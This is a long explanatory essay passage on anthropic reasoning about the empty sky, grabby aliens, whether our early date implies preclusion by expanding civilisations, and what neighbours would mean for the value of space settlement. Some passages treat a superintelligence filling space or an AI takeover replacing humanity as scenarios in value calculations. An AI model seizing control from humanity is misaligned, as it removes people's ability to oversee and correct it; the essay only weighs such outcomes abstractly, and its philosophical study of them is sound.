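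Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that this calculation ignores the fact that humanity exists. They compare our existence to a coin landing heads many times in a row. We judge whether the coin is fair by asking how likely a fair coin was to produce that run, and they think we should treat our own origin the same way. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). This chance is below 5 per cent when n is less than 0.051, so they exclude those values.

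Excluding the low values makes a large difference for the observable universe and a modest one for the Galaxy. In a repeat of the earlier calculation, it cut the share of results with fewer than one expected civilisation from 26 to 2.4 per cent for the observable universe, and from 48 to 32 per cent for the Galaxy. However, an expected number of one or more does not guarantee that another civilisation exists. If the expected number is exactly one, the chance of another, given that we exist, is 42 per cent. A single other civilisation in the observable universe would probably be billions of light-years away.

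Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is contested. Anyone asking the question must live where intelligence arose, and a large enough universe would contain someone to ask it even if n were tiny. They also left the silence out of their calculation. Including it would count against the highest values of n and so make solitude more likely again.

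## What does our own early date tell us?

The date at which our civilisation appeared may be evidence about future civilisations, which searches of the sky cannot detect. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and its smallest stars will burn for trillions of years. If nothing stops new civilisations from arising around those stars, nearly all civilisations will come after ours, and we are surprisingly early. If expanding civilisations will soon prevent new ones from arising, every civilisation like ours is early, and our date is what we should expect. On this argument, our early date is evidence for preclusion.

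### How early we are

Hanson and colleagues first calculated when advanced life would appear if no civilisation ever prevented another from arising. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest, called red dwarfs, can last some 2,000 times as long. Only about 8 per cent of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has about a million times the chance of producing it.

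The result depends heavily on the longest time a planet can stay habitable. If the limit is more than a trillion years, and stars of all sizes are equally suitable for life, less than 1 per cent of advanced life would have appeared by now. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, roughly the Sun's lifetime, and there are six hard steps, the share is still under 11 per cent. A one-in-ten coincidence hardly needs explaining, so the puzzle is serious only if planets around long-lived stars can produce intelligence.

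Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by arguing that grabby civilisations will fill the universe, and that any other intelligence must arise before then. This deadline applies to every form of life around every kind of star, so the explanation works even if intelligence can evolve in many different ways.

Hanson and colleagues also treat our date as a sample of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, although our descendants may never expand. They compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, which you can do without jumping. The comparison shows that a date can be informative about something that has not happened, but not that our date is a fair sample. Showing that it is fair requires a rule for reasoning about our own place among observers, and the two leading rules disagree.

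### Two worlds and two rules

Suppose history can go in only two ways. In world A, ten human-level civilisations arise, and then a superintelligence fills all of space. In world B, the same ten civilisations arise, nobody expands, and 990 more follow. We consider the two worlds equally likely at first, and then learn that we are among the first ten. The numbers come from a thought experiment in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), where God tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten people or a thousand, each in a numbered room.

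The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule of reasoning as if one were a random member of the actual observers in a chosen reference class. Let the class be human-level civilisations, and count each as one observer. In world A, all ten are among the first ten. In world B, only ten out of 1,000 are, so the chance of being one of them is 1 per cent. The probability of world A is then:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

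The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist. Before we learn our place in the order, SIA makes world B 100 times as likely as world A, because world B has 100 times as many civilisations that we might be. Learning that we are among the first ten favours world A by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the probability of world A is 50 per cent. Under SIA, our early date by itself is no evidence about whether anyone will come later.

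*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) uses an example from the philosopher John Leslie to defend the idea that civilisations that do not yet exist can affect what we should believe. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 others receive one several centuries later. If every recipient bets on living in the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, even though the 5,000 are not yet alive when the three place their bets.

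In Leslie's example, however, the later people are certain to exist, whereas in ours their existence is the point in dispute. Betting supports a different answer in our case. If there were many universes, half like world A and half like world B, and every civilisation among the first ten in its universe bet on A, only half would win. SSA would also give 50 per cent in that case, because all the universes would exist and their civilisations would belong to one large reference class. It gives 99 per cent only if just one of the two worlds exists.

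### Which observers count

SSA requires a reference class, and we have so far left out the minds that the superintelligence might make. Suppose it makes a million minds that each count as one observer. World A then has 1,000,010 observers, and the chance of being among the first ten civilisations is about one in 100,000. In world B the chance is still one in 100, so SSA now makes world B 1,000 times as likely as world A.

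World A loses its advantage once the superintelligence makes more than 990 minds, because world A then has more observers than world B. But human-level civilisations might make minds too. If each civilisation in both worlds made 1,000 machine minds, each world would have about a million observers, and the probability of world A would return to almost 50 per cent.

| Rule and reference class | Chance of being among the first ten in world A | Chance in world B | Probability of world A |
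|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, human-level civilisations | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| SSA, with a million minds made by the superintelligence | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| SSA, only those who already know they are among the first ten | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| SIA, with or without the million minds | Varies with the class | Varies with the class | 50% |

The choice of reference class therefore determines whether our early date supports preclusion, counts against it or has no bearing on it. Under SIA, the choice doesn't matter, because extra minds increase the weight of world A by the same factor as they reduce our share of its observers.

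The reference class that gives 99 per cent is hard to justify. Hanson and colleagues allow that new civilisations might arise inside grabby territory, but exclude them from the model's definition of a grabby civilisation because they could see that they were inside it. Similarly, we could exclude the superintelligence's minds from the reference class because they would know they were not an early civilisation. But the 990 latecomers in world B could also tell from the ageing stars that they were late. If we exclude everyone who could tell that their situation differs from ours, only the first ten remain, and the answer is 50 per cent.

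### Weighting minds by size

Pereira uses the widest possible class, all conscious observers at all times, to argue that superintelligence will probably never be common. Other animals vastly outnumber people, so if a mouse counts as much as a human, it is already a remarkable coincidence that we are human. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans.

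He then considers machines at least as far above the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse. If one such machine is built, he expects many others to follow or the first to keep growing. Either way, these machines would come to have most of the experience in the universe. A random portion of all experience would then almost certainly belong to a machine rather than a human. Since ours is human, Pereira concludes that such machines probably never dominate, which makes it less likely that we will create even one.

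In the two-world example, a single superintelligence that counted for as much as a million human-level civilisations would have the same effect as a million separate minds. The argument therefore favours world B, but we can't tell from it what would prevent superintelligence. Pereira suggests we might destroy ourselves first, or that superintelligence might be much harder to build than people think.

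Pereira considers the objection that the machines might not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a digital computer only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. Pereira replies that individual neurons understand nothing either, and that engineers could in any case build a machine that works as the brain does. If the superintelligence and the minds it makes are not conscious, they do not belong to Pereira's class, and the probability of world A returns to 99 per cent. Our early date would therefore support preclusion by unconscious machines but count against preclusion by conscious ones.

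The weighting also needs a measure of the size of a mind. Pereira suggests one from integrated information theory, which assigns a system a quantity of consciousness called phi. He accepts that whether human experience outweighs that of all other animals is an open question. If it doesn't, we are atypical even by his measure, and we have less reason to expect to be typical when compared with machines.

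### What SIA favours instead

SIA makes the two worlds equally likely only because both contain the same ten early civilisations. If world B had 100 civilisations by our date, SIA would make it ten times as likely as world A, giving it a probability of 91 per cent. In general, SIA favours whichever explanation of the empty sky allows the most civilisations to reach our stage.

Katja Grace used this in 2010 to argue that the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us, since a late filter lets more civilisations get this far. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the effect can be very strong. If we start with a 0.1 per cent chance that the filter is late, and a late filter would let a million times as many civilisations reach our stage, weighting by SIA raises that chance to 99.9 per cent.

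Like Lewis, Grace did not think AI was this late filter, because AI should be better than people at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. She concluded that SIA and the empty sky together should lower our confidence that AI will ever be powerful enough to travel between stars. This supports the alternative to preclusion.

Shulman and Bostrom think simulations may make this argument irrelevant. SIA counts everyone in a situation that looks like ours, including people inside a computer. Suppose the superintelligence in world A simulates 1,000 early civilisations whose members cannot tell that they are simulated. World A then has 1,010 civilisations that we might be, and world B has ten, so the probability of world A is 99 per cent. But we would almost certainly be simulated, and our apparent date would be a poor guide to the real one.

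### Does our existence show that AI is easy?

Some writers had argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. Shulman and Bostrom examined this different inference, which bears on the first step of the preclusion argument, that a strong superintelligence arises at all. The difficulty with the inference is that every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000.

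SSA therefore gives no reason to prefer easy evolution, as long as the class contains only evolved intelligent beings. Easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so SIA makes it that many times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Many people see such conclusions as a reason to reject SIA.

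Under SSA, evidence has to come from things that our existence does not guarantee. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently of us, and crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent. We would exist whether or not these animals were clever, so their abilities are evidence that at least some of the steps to intelligence are not extremely hard. They are weaker evidence about steps that came before the common ancestor, such as the first nervous systems, or about the steps from octopus-level to human-level intelligence.

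No second species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last steps are hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species on a planet usually prevents a second from evolving, without planning to, most civilisations will be alone on their planets whether or not the last steps are hard.

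### Kipping's weighting

Kipping applies SIA to a continuous range of universes. In his filling model, spreading systems start at a rate λ per galaxy. For a given speed and start time, the filled fraction of space is 1 − exp(−kλ), where k is a constant. He assumes that observers like us arise at a rate proportional to λ, but only where space is still unfilled. Their number is then proportional to:

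λ × exp(−kλ)

Raising λ produces more civilisations but leaves them less room. The slope of this expression is exp(−kλ) × (1 − kλ), so the number of observers peaks when kλ equals 1. At that point, 1 − 1/e of space, or about 63 per cent, is full. When kλ is 0.1, about 10 per cent of space is full and there are a quarter as many observers as at the peak. When kλ is 5, more than 99 per cent is full and the number of observers is 9 per cent of the peak.

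The figure of 63 per cent is less of a prediction than it seems, because it leaves out how likely each rate was beforehand. If we consider every power of ten equally likely over a very wide range of rates, then after Kipping's weighting, the fraction of space that is full is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 100 per cent. The weighting still makes an almost untouched universe improbable, since there is only a 1 per cent chance that less than 1 per cent of space is full.

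This result depends heavily on the assumption that observers and spreading systems arise at proportional rates. Let R be the rate at which human-level civilisations arise and p the share of them that start a spreading system, so that λ = pR. The number of observers is then proportional to R × exp(−kpR). If p is fixed, this number peaks where Kipping found. If p can also vary, multiplying R by 100 and dividing p by 100 leaves the filled fraction unchanged but gives 100 times as many observers. SIA then favours a universe in which civilisations are common and almost none of them expand, as in Grace's argument.

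Kipping also argues that SIA lends some support to the existence of spreading systems. Without them, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, but we see no sign of one. Something must therefore be limiting the number of civilisations or hiding them. Spreading systems that fill their habitats are one possible explanation, though he acknowledges that there are others.

All of this treats the present date as fixed, so it does not use the fact that we are early. Kipping briefly considers counting moments of observation over the whole history of the universe. He expects this to favour high values of λ, at which many observers arise quickly and then fill space. He offers this only as a rough argument, since his model is not meant for the far future.

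### If red dwarf planets are lifeless

Our date is surprising only if many civilisations could arise much later. Suppose there is a third world, C, in which the same ten civilisations arise and nobody expands, but no others follow because planets around long-lived stars cannot produce intelligence. If the reference class is human-level civilisations, our early date does not favour world A over world C under SSA, since we are certain to be among the first ten in both. If all three worlds start out equally likely, the probability of world A falls from 99 to just under 50 per cent. If the class also includes the superintelligence's million minds, world C has a probability of 99 per cent.

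Planets around red dwarfs may not be habitable. To be warm enough for liquid water, a planet must orbit so close to its dim star that one side may always face the star. Flares may strip away its atmosphere, a runaway greenhouse effect may dry it out, and the planet may receive too little ultraviolet light early on for life to begin.

Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out intelligence only if it has to evolve much as it did on Earth. They think most of the problems matter little to life on ocean-covered planets, which seem to be common. They also tested a factor that favours heavier stars, making a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass about 1,000 times less suitable. Our date still looked early unless there were very few hard steps or habitable lifetimes were short.

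That test may understate the disadvantage of a dim star. On their approximation, a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about 1,000 times as long as the Sun. With six hard steps, the extra time could multiply a planet's chance of producing intelligence by up to 10^18, so dividing that chance by 1,000 once makes little difference. But if such a planet supported much less life, every step would take longer. If each step took 1,000 times as long, the extra time would give no advantage. A smaller slowdown, on a planet that still had life, would remove part of the advantage.

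Our star also provides some evidence that red dwarf planets rarely produce intelligence. A deadline would explain why we arose early, but not why we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf. If planets around all stars were equally likely to have produced a civilisation by now, the chance of finding ourselves around a star that lasts no longer than the Sun would be about 5 per cent. The chance would be much higher if red dwarf planets rarely produced intelligence. This inference also relies on SSA, so anyone who uses SSA to argue from our date should accept our star as evidence about red dwarfs.

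The Sun's age raises a further problem for the idea that there were many hard steps. If planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and there are more than about four hard steps, fewer than a tenth of the civilisations appearing now should have a star as young as ours. Hanson and colleagues take this as a sign that either there were fewer steps or life began around an older star and later reached the Earth.

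### Letting everything vary

Tristan Cook's model lets the number of hard steps, the longest habitable lifetime, the speed of expansion and the share of civilisations that expand vary together. Under SIA, other expanding civilisations will almost certainly appear in the region we could reach. Under SSA, with a reference class of observers in civilisations that have not expanded, there is about an 85 per cent chance that none will.

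The SSA result is the opposite of Hanson and colleagues' conclusion, although both use the same rule and much the same reference class. In Cook's model, the easiest way to make our date typical is to suppose that planets do not stay habitable for very long, which removes the need for a deadline. If we were certain that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life, SSA would favour other expanding civilisations after all.

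Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues use two reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps partly from how much longer the Earth will remain habitable, which in effect compares us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as ours. But they call us early compared with civilisations on planets of every lifetime. If we use the first class throughout, we are not especially early, because star formation will end and nearly all such civilisations will arise within about 50 billion years. If we use the second class throughout, SSA counts against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived planets that makes us look early. Cook accepts that there are other reasons to expect many hard steps, such as how difficult particular stages of evolution seem to be.

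Lukas Finnveden had earlier treated this as a question about how we should act, given that everyone in our situation may make the same choice. Cook applied this approach to his own model. The approach gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations like ours, and to worlds where our choices would make the most difference. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare in the universe should then act as if other expanding civilisations were almost certain to appear in the region we could reach. Someone who cares about average welfare should act as if there will probably be none, because our descendants would affect the average more if they had no neighbours.

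## What does each outcome mean for the long-run future?

Whether our descendants have neighbours matters only if it matters who uses the space and what they do with it. The four outcomes described at the beginning differ in how many minds could exist, how varied they would be, whose values would shape their lives, and what anyone could still change later.

### If one civilisation fills the region

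In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it has about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. Each computer could therefore run 10^25 simulated minds, for a total of 10^38 across the supercluster. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10^38 fewer lives. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate for biological humans. With ten billion around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

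The reachable region is far larger than the supercluster, but Bostrom noted that the bigger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it first. His argument also depends on the moral assumptions that the lives would be worth living, that each person's welfare counts in full however many others exist, and that future lives count as much as present ones. He thought the conclusion would still hold if the last two were relaxed somewhat.

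The first assumption worries people who prioritize reducing suffering. The essayist Brian Tomasik has long warned that settling space could multiply suffering on the same scale as happiness, for example among wild animals on newly habitable planets or sentient programs inside simulations. If one in a million of Bostrom's 10^38 simulated lives were miserable, there would be 10^32 miserable lives, compared with the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived.

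Whether the miserable lives outweigh the happy ones depends on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. If one miserable life cancels out w happy ones, expansion does more harm than good if more than 1/(1 + w) of all lives are miserable. That threshold is one half when w is 1 and about 1 per cent when w is 100.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), philosophers and other writers debated whether preventing extinction matters more than improving the future. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, saw no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, although he thought it could be good to prevent bad lives. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, expected our descendants to devote very little energy to causing suffering, but he thought maximum suffering would be much worse than maximum pleasure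 would be good.

A civilisation without rivals would shape all these lives according to the goals it started with. MacAskill argued in the symposium that if value rises in proportion to resources, plausibly only a tiny fraction of the ways to use those resources come close to the best. A civilisation could then survive and fill the whole region, yet achieve almost none of the possible value. Its minds might also be nearly identical, unless its founders valued variety.

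Later generations could correct a poor start only if the founding goals allowed it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that moments of lock-in, when some distribution of power or set of values becomes effectively permanent, may well come within our lifetimes. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that extinction seemed to him at least as likely. He also worried that the effects of attempts to improve values would fade over time unless something locked them in.

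### If several civilisations divide it

If the grabby aliens model is right about how much territory each civilisation would hold, roughly 700 to 200,000 such territories would fit into a region as large as the one we could reach. That region could hold about as many minds as it would under a single civilisation, since the expanding civilisations would still fill it. But no single set of values would govern more than a small part of it, and a civilisation with terrible values would ruin only its own territory unless it took more by war.

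Neighbouring civilisations could also improve the outcome by bargaining. Suppose one civilisation runs simulations that include suffering, and removing the suffering would reduce its output by half a star's worth. If its neighbour cares enough about the suffering to hand over a whole star on the border in return for removing it, both gain.

The same concern makes the neighbour vulnerable to threats. A ruthless civilisation could threaten to create suffering it has no other use for, to make the neighbour give up more stars. A single civilisation indifferent to suffering would have no such reason to create it, so conflict between several could produce worse results than rule by one. Forethought's *Better Futures* examines whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly great future, and treats threats as a separate problem.

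Civilisations that bargain can revise their borders and agreements for as long as they can reach each other. Once cosmic expansion has separated the groups of galaxies, nobody could enforce an agreement between them.

### If minds stay local or destroy themselves

If minds stay local, far fewer of them can exist. Suppose all 880,000 civilisations in the earlier illustration arise in the Milky Way and each settles one star. Together they would use about one star in 114,000, and most of them would not exist at the same time.

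If many civilisations arose independently, the Galaxy's future would not depend on a single set of values. Suppose each civilisation has a 30 per cent chance of developing good values. If one of them fills the Galaxy, there is a 70 per cent chance that the whole Galaxy goes badly. If 880,000 develop independently, the share that goes well will almost certainly be between 29.8 and 30.2 per cent. The expected share is 30 per cent either way, so independence makes the result more predictable but no better on average. The average could rise if civilisations learned from one another, perhaps by radio.

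Local civilisations also remain able to revise their values or expand, although one that expands may stop others within its reach from developing independently.

Civilisations that destroy themselves produce even fewer lives. If all 880,000 ended at our stage, with about 100 billion members each over their history, the total would be about 10^17. That is a millionth of the number of biological people Bostrom thought could live in the Virgo Supercluster at one time. The region would remain open, though, to later arrivals with their own values.

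Some other intelligences might also come from Earth. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth survives, including AI. He gave a 1 to 5 per cent chance that a disaster this century will kill humans and most other mammals and that technological intelligence will never evolve here again. Mogensen doubted that another species would replace us, because evolution seems unlikely to produce a technological culture like ours a second time.

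### What if others took our place?

The loss from humanity's failure depends partly on who would use the region instead. Let the value of our using it be 1. If we never expand, others take a share r of the space we would have used, and their use of it is worth v relative to ours. They therefore make up r × v of the loss:

value of our expansion = 1 − r × v

If others would take 90 per cent of our space and use it half as well, our expansion is worth 0.55. The values of r and v in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

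| Share others would take (r) | Worth of their use relative to ours (v) | Value of our expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −0.8 |

A negative v means the others' use of the space would be worse than leaving it empty, perhaps because they would fill it with suffering. Our expansion is then worth more than 1, because it keeps them out as well as creating value. But if v is greater than 1/r, which is about 1.11 in these examples, the others would use the space so much better than we would that our expansion would do harm.

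The formula assumes that our own use would be good. To drop that assumption, let a be the value of our use and b the value of theirs, with empty space valued at zero. Our expansion is then worth a − r × b. If a is −1, b is 0.5 and r is still 0.9, our expansion is worth −1.45.

v also depends on what one cares about. Someone who wants human culture to continue would put v near zero, however well the others lived. A reply in the discussion of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* argues that if we value something only because humans value it, impartiality requires us to value what aliens value too. MacAskill added that our choices today change which people will be born in our own future but not which aliens will exist far away, so we can benefit particular aliens by leaving resources for them.

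The kind of failure matters too, because an AI that replaces humanity and expands takes the space that others would have used. With r at 0.9 and v at 0.5, extinction that leaves nothing running loses 55 per cent of the value, while a takeover by an AI whose civilisation is worth nothing loses all of it. People disagree about whether such a civilisation would be worth nothing, which may depend on whether its AIs are conscious and, if so, whether their lives are good. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance of many conscious AIs after an AI takeover at 80 per cent or more, whereas Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, expected a single AI without consciousness.

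### Riché's estimates

In 2025 the researcher Maxime Riché tried to estimate both r and v. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, as he calls it, is that others would take most of our space. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that they would use it about as well as we would.

Riché took his estimates of r from Finnveden's and Cook's models. In Finnveden's model, a civilisation like ours gets about 5 per cent of the space it could reach. If that civilisation didn't exist, 36 per cent of its share would stay empty and others would take the remaining 64 per cent. Riché estimated this last figure at 84 per cent for Cook's model by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs.

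Both figures follow Finnveden and Cook in counting the effect of everyone in exactly our situation, which gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations, where others would take most of our space. If we count only what our own choice causes, worlds where we are alone matter most, because there we could use the whole region. Riché then puts r at no more than 50 per cent on Cook's model and 1 per cent on Finnveden's. Most of the difference from the earlier figures comes from a dispute about how to make decisions, which astronomical observations cannot settle.

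Riché also listed corrections in both directions. Another species might evolve on Earth and expand in our place, which would raise r. Others might arrive much later than we would have, after some stars had burned out, which he guessed would reduce the 84 per cent to 79.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* bases its estimate of v on what Riché calls the Mediocrity Principle. Under this principle, if we have no information that sets our future civilisation apart from others, we should assume that they would all produce similar value. We can hardly predict what any of these civilisations would do, so humanity would have to be strikingly unusual to justify a different estimate. Riché guessed that v is between 0.95 and 0.99, and used 0.9 to be cautious. With v at 0.9 and r at 0.84, our expansion is worth 0.24, so preventing extinction matters about a quarter as much as it would if nobody else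 could take the region.

This precision is misleading. Riché's 80 per cent range for v is 0.25 to 2, which gives a range of 0.79 to −0.68 for the value of our expansion when r is 0.84.

In Tremlett's symposium, John told Riché that he found saturation plausible if there are other civilisations in the region we can affect, but that he didn't find similarity plausible. He said he can help steer humanity, but not aliens, towards a better future, and that he thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that similarity is about the value we should expect from each kind of civilisation, not anyone's ability to influence it.

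MacAskill similarly objected that if people today can make our future much better or much worse, it is arbitrary to pick one of those possible futures and assume that aliens will do equally well. He preferred to ask how our prospects compare with those of a random civilisation. Riché answered that the choice hardly matters if our efforts change the expected value of our future by less than 1 per cent, though it could matter a great deal for someone choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

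MacAskill nevertheless regarded the likely presence of others as a reason to work on improving the future rather than on preventing total extinction. A small calculation shows why. If s is the chance that we expand, the expected value of the region is:

s × a + (1 − s) × r × b

Suppose our chance of expanding, s, is 0.5, the value of our using the region, a, is 1, and the value of others using it, b, is 0.9. If nobody else would take the region, raising our chance of expanding by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected value, and making our use of the region 10 per cent better adds 0.05. If others would take 84 per cent of the region when we don't expand, the first change adds only 0.024, while the second still adds 0.05.

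### Haste and care

Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, even though he attributes a huge number of lost lives to each century of delay. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the resources would last a billion years, raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of use.

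A century of delay would lose us very little to cosmic expansion or alien neighbours. Only about 300 of the 20 billion galaxies we can now reach would move out of reach, and aliens expanding at half the speed of light would take about 0.00003 per cent of even the smallest territory in the grabby aliens model. If a century of careful thought led us to use that territory 1 per cent better, the gain would be about 30,000 times that loss.

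A century's delay could matter much more if the rivals live on Earth. When several states or companies can launch probes, one that waits to think may lose everything to one that doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that could arise if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They argue that some solutions, such as power-sharing agreements, are feasible only before superintelligence arrives, and they recommend starting early on a legal framework for property claims in space.

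Waiting can also be dangerous. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, a 100-year pause would have to make the eventual outcome at least 20 per cent better to be worthwhile. With a risk of 1 per cent, an improvement of about 1 per cent would be enough. A civilisation could lower the risk by first settling a few nearby star systems, then taking its time to decide whether to send self-replicating probes everywhere else.

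The balance is different for someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Bostrom reckoned that if those people have no chance of benefiting from space, each would lose about 40 years of life on average to extinction. He considered this a very large disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty and disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, they have a reason to want technology sooner, but must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

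### Choosing to stay

Some people would prefer our descendants not to expand at all. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill imagined a society he called "Common-sense Eutopia", in which a very large and happy population has ended war, restored the Earth and reached a complete understanding of science. It never leaves the solar system, and ends with the Sun's red giant phase in about five billion years.

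About 10^22 stars are within reach, so someone who values every star equally must consider this society almost worthless compared with what was possible. They would even accept near-certain extinction in exchange for a slightly better than one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around every star. MacAskill found this very hard to accept. He was also reluctant to exchange the society for a 10 per cent chance of one 20 times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, although the gamble doubles the expected size. He thought that if value has an upper limit, a society this good might already be more than halfway to it.

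He admitted that views on which extra resources matter less and less have serious problems too. St Jules worried that they lead people to favour themselves, or those whose moral status is most certain. Lukas Gloor, another participant, gave a reason for restraint that does not depend on an upper limit. Many people's goals require few resources, and a society like this one gives them and their families the continuity they want.

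Restraint would also avoid spreading suffering and would leave room for new minds. Under the formula, it is the better choice if our use of space would probably be bad, or if others would use it much better than we would.

But other civilisations could still fill the region if we stayed at home. If they would take 90 per cent of it, our restraint mostly changes who fills it, and if v is negative, the civilisation that takes our place does harm with the space. The local society would also remain exposed. In the grabby aliens model, our descendants would meet another civilisation in 200 million to two billion years if they expanded. If they stayed put, the other civilisation's front would have to cover the whole distance alone, which would take up to twice as long if we ignore cosmic expansion. The front would still arrive within about four billion years, before MacAskill's society had ended.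 The newcomers could by then control thousands of galaxies, and the local society would survive only if they allowed it to.

A cautious civilisation might therefore claim space without filling it, using a quiet network of bases like the one Ivliev describes. But the bases would need a great deal of industry to stop a front, and the civilisation would have to decide which others could expand. It would then no longer be local, and minds that arose among its bases would be only as independent as it allowed.
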